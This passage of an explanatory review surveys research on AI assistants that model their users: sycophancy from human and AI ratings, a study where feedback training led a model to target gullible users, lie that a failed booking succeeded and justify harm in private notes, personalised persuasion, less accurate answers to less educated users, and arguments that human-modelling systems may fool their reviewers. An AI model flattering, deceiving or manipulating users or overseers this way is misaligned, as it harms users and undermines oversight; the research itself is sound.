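The supplement example assumed a bonus for agreement. The usual explanation for such a bonus is that people who rate replies prefer to be agreed with, and training passes this preference on to the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked three collections of human ratings and found weaker support for this explanation than they might have expected. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest when the user was right.

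The preference for agreeable replies also depended on the raters and their instructions. Chatbot Arena asks members of the public to compare models. When a user made an invalid moral claim, its raters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. Raters in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, slightly favoured the less agreeable reply.

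Sycophancy can also come from the language model that often replaces human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring guides for desirable qualities such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with guides for 20 such qualities and for their opposites. The rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with guides for the qualities and 36.9% with guides for their opposites. The researchers had picked these qualities because they seemed likely to cause trouble. When they chose 20 qualities at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it. The experiment shows how a well-meant instruction can reward agreement, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

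### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Afterwards, those given a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves more in the right than those given one that didn't flatter them, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Yet they rated the chatbot's replies 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the behaviour that made people feel more in the right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, later reported similar harm across three experiments with 2,405 people.

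Nobody knew who was at fault in the 800 conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. An earlier experiment with 804 people avoided this problem by using invented dilemmas in which most human judges had blamed the user. The effects were larger in that experiment.

A broader experiment found that ordinary chatbots helped people make decisions despite flattering them. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decision tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either right away or after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, the gap between people with opposite leanings was 0.22 standard deviations smaller after a chat than without one, and accuracy on tasks with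 a right answer improved by 0.12. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected chatting to widen the gap.

When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, it narrowed the gap less, but it still didn't leave people further apart than no chat did. This is compatible with the results of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a flattering chatbot with a franker one, because flawed advice can be better than none and still worse than frank advice. The two teams also found different preferences. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked the extra-sycophantic chatbot less than the ordinary one, perhaps because people enjoy some validation but tire of more.

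An assistant can also mislead without saying anything false, by choosing which examples to show. Suppose a hidden rule allows any whole number, but a person starts out thinking it equally likely that the rule allows only even numbers. The assistant shows three even numbers because they fit the even-only guess. If the person assumes the examples were chosen at random, each one doubles the odds of the even-only rule, and the person ends up 89% sure of a false rule. Three random examples would include an odd number seven times out of eight, which would show that the even-only rule is wrong.

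*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested this idea with people trying to find a number rule. Among the 105 participants who used an ordinary GPT model, confidence rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation over three rounds, much as it did with a model set up to confirm participants' guesses.

Warning users that a chatbot might be sycophantic helps somewhat. In simulations reported in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), users who suspected this became convinced of a falsehood much less often, though some still did. The simulated users reasoned perfectly from what they knew, so the result is a best case for warnings.

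### Learning which users are easily swayed

An assistant can do more than agree with users to win their approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on feedback like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down in a chat window. The model held thousands of conversations with simulated users, and another language model decided how each user would react. Training made replies like the approved ones more likely, and the process was then repeated with the updated model.

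At first, every simulated user could be won over by harmful replies. Within a few cycles, the assistant was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or commit theft. In another scenario, a booking tool failed out of the user's sight. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. This required no bad intention, just as a planner can produce a white lie because it saves time.

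Most real people would presumably not approve of such replies, so Williams and colleagues next made only a small share of users in a therapy-like chat "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Each user's background contained hints, for example that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. When just 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. The same happened when the backgrounds didn't describe anyone as gullible.

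A hypothetical example with approval scores shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 98 out of 100 users rate good advice 0.8 and harmful advice 0.1, while the other two rate good advice 0.2 and harmful advice 0.9.

| What the assistant does | Total approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 78.8 |
| Gives everyone harmful advice | 11.6 |
| Gives harmful advice only to the two | 80.2 |

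The assistant scores highest by treating everyone well when it cannot tell users apart, but by targeting the two gameable users when it can. Although the gain is under 2%, nothing in the reward discourages targeting them. The targeting is also hard for an outsider to detect, because someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of finding no gameable user and so seeing neither kind of harm.

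### Fixes that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. The harmful behaviour barely declined, even when these examples made up 75% of the data, but the model's scores on standard safety tests improved. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was under control. Even without the added examples, the model trained with only 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model on tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

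They then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, the assistant stopped lying about the booking but began talking users out of it, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Training had produced another way to avoid the user's displeasure, one that the filter didn't flag as harmful.

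Reading the model's reasoning was not a dependable safeguard either. When the researchers let the model write private notes before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice in those notes as good for the user.

The users in these experiments and their approval were simulated. Williams and colleagues admit that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, and testing it on vulnerable people would be unethical. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not how often commercial training does. They are still a clear case of harm from an accurate user model, because the better the assistant was at recognising gameable users, the more of them it would have exposed to harm. The lasting remedy is to stop rewarding the assistant for approval that a harmful reply can win. In the meantime, developers can give the assistant the same request with different user backgrounds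 and compare the advice, which would reveal differences that an average over all users hides.

### Persuasion with personal information

Someone may also build a system to change people's minds, and give it personal information about them to help. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to show that this works very well. Participants spent about ten minutes debating a social or political question from an assigned side, against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with this information than when it was a person without it.

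That comparison changes both the opponent and the information. The original paper also reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with the information and GPT-4 without it (p = 0.04), but the p-value was miscalculated. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) correct it to 0.07 and advise caution in attributing the advantage to personalisation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison with far more people. It tested three ways of using personal information: putting it in the prompt, training the model on personalised conversations, and training a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

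| | Salvi and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 900, of whom 300 debated GPT-4 | 76,977 |
| Setting | Timed debate on an assigned side | Conversation about the person's own opinion |
| Information | Six demographic facts | Opinion and reasons, with demographic and political facts in two of the methods |
| Effect of adding it to an AI | Odds 49% higher (95% interval −3% to +128%) | 0.43 points more on a 100-point scale (0.22 to 0.64) |

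The results are compatible because there were too few debates to distinguish a large effect from almost none, while the larger study could measure a very small one. In the larger study, an ordinary instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points. Personalisation added about a twentieth of that, and never more than one point with any of the three methods.

Most of the persuasion seems to have come from information about the issue. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of opinion change, so the effect of the personal information was comparable to that of one or two extra claims. Some of the claims were false, and the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

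*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised political messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) defends an earlier result in which demographic tailoring of political messages added no benefit, but warns that stronger models or other methods might do better. The kind of information used may also matter. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), messages matched to people's psychological profiles had significantly more influence across studies with 1,788 participants.

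Persuasion can fail when the system's profile of the user is wrong. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person consistently did worse than generic ones, while correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in one of two studies. Correcting the profile would therefore help the persuader, but it would help the user only if the user wanted to be persuaded.

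Withholding personal information from the system would remove only the small part of the effect that depends on it. Disclosure is meant to reduce the rest. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot intends to persuade them makes it less persuasive. Disclosure may not be enough when the chatbot is selling something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot promoted randomly chosen products. Shoppers picking at random would have chosen one of them about 20% of the time, but more than half of shoppers chose one even after learning at the start that the chatbot would promote certain products.

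### Worse answers for some users

A user model can also make answers worse without benefiting anyone. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) examined how language models answered users who differed in education, English fluency and country of origin. All the models gave less accurate answers to users with less education or weaker English, and the drop was largest for users with both. Accuracy fell sharply for users from Iran. The gap was much smaller for foreign users with more education. Claude also withheld information from less educated users more often.

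The paper suggests two causes that may work together. Training on human ratings may reward less accurate answers to people who seem less educated, perhaps because they are less likely to catch mistakes. Models may also mistake non-native speakers for people with little education. If 30% of users who make mistakes in English left school early, an assistant that treats them all as if they had will misjudge the other 70%.

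These causes need different remedies. If the assistant has misjudged a user's education, it can ask, or the user can correct the estimate on a dashboard such as TalkTuner. Neither remedy helps a user who really did leave school early, because the estimate is already right and the fault lies in how the assistant uses it. A user's education may be a good reason to choose simpler words, but it is never a good reason to give a false answer or leave out a warning. Developers could test for this fault by asking the same factual questions on behalf of different users, allowing the wording of the answers to vary but counting any change in the facts as an error.

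These findings are from 2024, and newer models have replaced the ones tested, so it is unclear whether the models of 2026 treat users this unequally. Higher overall accuracy wouldn't settle the question, because a model can improve for everyone and still do worse for some users than for others. The test is worth repeating because the newer models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested still changed their replies in response to a one-paragraph profile.

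## Whether AI should be designed around models of people

An assistant can use the same estimate of a user to improve a reply or to flatter, persuade or mislead that user. Some critics therefore doubt that designers should build models of users, and others expect better AI to make these models unnecessary.

### The case for building them in

Kambhampati cites evolutionary theories that people developed their brains less to escape from lions than to cooperate and compete with one another. If so, social intelligence is central to intelligence, and adding an interface afterwards can't give it to a machine that lacks it. Kambhampati also suspects that many people fear AI partly because its famous successes came in work far from people or in competition with them. He expects the public to accept systems more readily if they are designed to work with people.

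The evolutionary argument explains why people need social intelligence, but a machine might help people without it, as a calculator does. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) make a narrower argument about machines that take part in a person's thinking, which they call thought partners. They set three requirements. The machine has to understand the user's goals, limits and beliefs, which may be false. The user has to be able to understand the machine. The user and the machine also need a shared and accurate picture of the world, because otherwise they could agree and still be wrong.

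Collins and colleagues want designers to build these properties in explicitly, because they think properties that a language model may pick up from human text can be brittle. One of their examples, WatChat, explains surprising results to programmers. It represents possible misconceptions about a programming language as small programs with bugs and looks for one that would have produced the result the programmer expected.

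In JavaScript, for instance, sorting the numbers 10, 9 and 1 gives 1, 10, 9, because the language compares them as text by default. A programmer who expected 1, 9, 10 probably thinks it compares them as numbers, so the explanation should correct that belief. Someone who is surprised that sorting changed the original list has a different misconception and needs a different explanation. The rescue robot also corrected the commander's beliefs, but it already had the commander's map, whereas WatChat has to infer what the programmer believes.

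These examples show that explicit models of people can be built, but not that they help people more than an ordinary language model would. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that no medical system yet meets their requirements.

Another argument concerns the people who check AI systems for harmful behaviour. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, argue that involving a person doesn't guarantee good judgement, so designers have to plan for known human weaknesses, such as deferring to the machine. They collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions, many of them about whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a chatbot was lying. Groups of three people, judged by their most common answer, got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3%. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which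 to believe would have scored 78.0%.

The researchers then tested two kinds of help. One showed people three possible answers with reasons. The other split the question into parts and filled in those the AI was confident about. On questions the AI got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 37% without help to 21% with the first method, and from 36% to 22% with the second. Accuracy rose with help on questions the AI got right, so the overall scores hardly showed the loss.

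There is no record that Shi and colleagues assigned people to the conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the results. The results still support the claim that oversight needs deliberate design. They also show how hard such design is, because the first method already hid the AI's ranking and confidence to discourage people from deferring to it.

### When the machine knows its judges

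In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argue for caution about models of people in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work). Suppose such a system designs a city's transport network, and its plans look good to the people reviewing them. A plan that looks good probably is good if the system knows little about people, but a system that models people may have found a plan that merely convinces the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject.

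Suppose half of all plans are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. An approved plan then has an 82% chance of being good. If the system has learned what reviewers like, so that they approve 80% of its bad plans, the chance falls to 53%. The reviewers have been just as careful, but their approval is now much weaker evidence that a plan is good.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a small design error could do more harm in a system with an accurate model of people, because such a system already has much of what it needs to manipulate them. For example, if a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of the objective, a puzzle-solving system would fail at puzzles, but a system meant to satisfy people's preferences would work against those preferences.

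They admit that avoiding human models is difficult. A transport network is for people, for example, so it is hard to even specify the task of designing one without describing what people want. They don't consider their arguments decisive, and mainly ask for more practical research on systems that work without human models.

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a discussion between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. Shah's main reply is that avoiding human models would rule out a valuable safeguard, which is having people judge how a system reasons as well as its results. The system would learn about people from those judgements, whereas it may learn little about them if they judge only its results, but Shah thinks the added oversight could make it much safer.

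Garrabrant is more pessimistic about oversight. He thinks that after twenty years of effort, people might be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people. But he sees no hope of distinguishing a system that is manipulating its overseers from one that is honestly cooperating with them. The two agree that it would be safer to steer AI towards work such as physics and engineering than towards sales and marketing.

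Developers have less choice about this than they did in 2019, when Kumar and Garrabrant warned that AI trained on human text was much more likely to model people than AI trained in an artificial world. Today's leading assistants all learn from human text. Leaving out an explicit user model therefore doesn't produce the kind of system Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, because the assistant may still form an implicit model that its users can't read. Their argument is still a good reason not to add personal records or special training in persuasion where the task doesn't need them. It is also a reason to use checks that don't depend on human approval, such as running the transport plan through a traffic simulation.

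### Tools or teammates

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the idea of machines as partners. Shneiderman (2021) recalls debating Pattie Maes of MIT in 1997. Maes wanted software agents that took the initiative because they knew their users' interests, while Shneiderman wanted software that people could understand and control. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the two positions to the 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider imagined computers as colleagues and Douglas Engelbart wanted them to augment human abilities.

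Shneiderman argues that people are responsible for what they do with a machine, so they need to be able to predict what it will do. He therefore prefers "supertools" to teammates. For example, to help an older person clear the table, he would build a small dishwasher into or beside the table instead of sending a robot to collect the plates, so that the person could do the job without waiting for help.

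Shneiderman accepts automation but wants people to choose how much help they get and to be able to override it. *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (Shneiderman, 2022) points out that a programmable thermostat is automatic and still gives people more control over the temperature. Shneiderman also warns against too much human control, since a car might reasonably stop its driver from following another car too closely.

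An experiment with more than 1,200 managers supports his concern about responsibility. All of them reviewed the same document, which contained errors, but the researchers attributed it to a human employee, an AI tool or an AI employee (Fortune, 2026). *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that presenting the AI as an employee led managers to find 18% fewer errors. It also reduced individual accountability for errors by 9 percentage points and raised the accountability attributed to the AI by 8. In a related survey described by MIT IDE, 31% of managers said they already presented AI as a teammate or employee.

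This is evidence against the label, but the experiment didn't change what the software knew about its users. A system can model its user and still look and behave like a tool. Defenders of teaming also reject the idea that a teammate must be an equal. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) argues that people should stay in charge of the team. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) reports a similar reply from Shneiderman's critics, who say that a machine can be a teammate to humans without being a human-like one.

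Users seem to want an AI that is partly a colleague and partly a tool. The professionals interviewed by Petridis and colleagues wanted an AI that would contribute ideas early in a project, but they also wanted to be blunter with it than they could be with a colleague. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers set up 54 assistants, about three each. Some based them on difficulties they knew they often had, so the writers supplied the user model. They allowed 31 of the assistants to respond to all three triggers: a pause in typing, the end of a sentence and a selection of text. The writers gave the software a good deal of initiative but kept control over when it could act.

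Some of Shneiderman's advice also calls for a user model. He recommends systems that alert drivers and medical staff to help them stay vigilant, and these systems work best if they can estimate when someone's attention is slipping. His disagreement with Maes is therefore mostly about who takes the initiative and who is responsible for the result.

### Whether general capability is enough

Explicit user models may also be a temporary aid that better AI will make unnecessary. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton argues that general methods using more computation have repeatedly beaten methods based on researchers' understanding of a problem. A hand-written theory of how people choose or what they believe could be overtaken in the same way. Some of the *Overcooked* agents learned to estimate a partner's skill without being told to, and GPT-5-mini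 followed users' preferences far better than smaller models trained specifically to do so.

Collins and colleagues would answer that such abilities are unreliable. That reply gets weaker as models improve, but two others don't.

Intelligence can't supply missing information, such as the audience a user has in mind for an article. To find out, an assistant has to ask the user or consult a record of earlier conversations, so a designer has to decide how often it may ask and what it may remember. Capability also doesn't determine what training rewards. If an assistant is rewarded for approval, making it more capable will make it better at winning approval.

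The objection is therefore stronger against hand-written theories of human thinking than against designing for users. It also weakens Kambhampati's claim that designers must build in social abilities from the start. Today's assistants first learn from general text, and developers adapt them to conversation afterwards. But that later training changes the network itself rather than just adding an interface.

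### Whether people will have anything left to add

Complementary strengths may disappear as AI improves. Shi and colleagues searched for questions that both people and AI sometimes get wrong, and they rejected datasets most often because AI was already too good at them. In one test of spotting hidden backdoors in code, for example, AI was right 95.8% of the time. They kept only datasets on which AI scored below 70%, so their results may make people's contribution look larger than it is across all tasks.

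Their figures suggest that a second opinion from people would become less useful as AI improves. At present, when only one of the two is right, the people are right 45% of the time and Sonnet 55%. If Sonnet's accuracy rose to 98%, and people stayed as accurate as they are now both on the questions it gets right and on those it gets wrong, the people's share would fall to 3%. Even a perfect method of finding the cases where only the people are right would then raise accuracy by less than one percentage point.

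But people can contribute things that don't depend on being more accurate than the machine. One is private information. A tenant knows whether a letter about the rent has frightened them, and a commander may have heard something from another team. This advantage shrinks as assistants gain access to more messages, records and sensors, though that access also reduces people's privacy.

People also supply goals. A benchmark usually states the task, so a high score shows that a system can carry out instructions, but not that it can decide what people should want. *Position* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026), which treats AI as part of the user's thinking, proposes leaving goals and value judgements to people, but it doesn't show that machines will remain worse at these things.

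Authority is the human contribution that depends least on skill. A patient's consent to an operation matters even if a machine would make a better choice. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a person and an AI can make more accurate decisions together while weakening accountability or patients' trust. Better AI doesn't remove a person's authority, but that authority means little if they approve whatever the machine suggests. Gutoreva and colleagues call this habit "cognitive surrender". If AI keeps improving, the main purpose of human-aware design may become helping people work out what they want and understand what they are approving.

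### Law and inferred traits

The European Union's AI Act restricts some uses of user models. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers a system's effects as well as its objectives, so it could apply to assistants that learn manipulation from user feedback without anyone intending it. The Act also bans systems that harmfully exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. That list doesn't include gullibility alone, and ordinary flattery would rarely cause enough harm to fall under either ban.

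Another ban covers systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm, so an office assistant that infers annoyance from the words of a message falls outside it. A system that detects a driver's tiredness also falls outside the ban, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion.

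For high-risk uses such as hiring, Article 14 requires providers to design their systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, override the system and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness is a modest standard, since someone can know about the bias and still miss errors. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. As of December 2026, the bans are binding, but the starting date for the oversight duties depends on that delay.

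The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers inferred traits as well as facts that people provide. If an assistant's record says that a named user is probably depressed, that is personal data even if it is wrong. The user can ask to see it and have it corrected, and can often have it erased. Applying these rights to a user model raises practical problems:

- **Consent.** Someone who agrees to let an assistant remember conversations may not realise that it can infer their education or politics from them. For consent to mean much, the developer would have to name the traits and their uses. A user might accept simpler wording based on their education but refuse sales messages based on it.
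- **Inspection.** A developer can easily show users written notes. It can show estimates in a network's activations only through probes, which may miss traits or misread them.
- **Deletion.** Erasing the note about depression achieves little if the assistant keeps the conversations that led to it, because it can draw the same conclusion again. An estimate in the activations may not be stored at all, since the network can form it afresh from the user's wording each time. The useful control would be to stop the trait from affecting replies, and to test whether that worked.

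These rights also don't guarantee that a user model serves the user. Collins and colleagues call models of people "inherently dual-use" and warn that an assistant could seem aligned with its user while serving more powerful interests.

### Where the sides part

Part of the dispute is about values, such as how much privacy people should give up for better help. But much of it depends on factual questions:

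- Do real people get better results from an AI system with a user model than from the same system without one?
- Can overseers distinguish a system that is manipulating them from one that is cooperating? Garrabrant thinks not, and Shah is more hopeful.
- How much useful work can AI do while knowing little about people?
- Do people who can set a system's initiative and correct its user model catch as many of its errors as people using a plain tool?
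- Will the user models that AI forms by itself become as reliable, and as easy to correct, as those that designers build?
- As AI becomes more accurate, how long will people's corrections remain useful, and can any method pick out the ones worth following?
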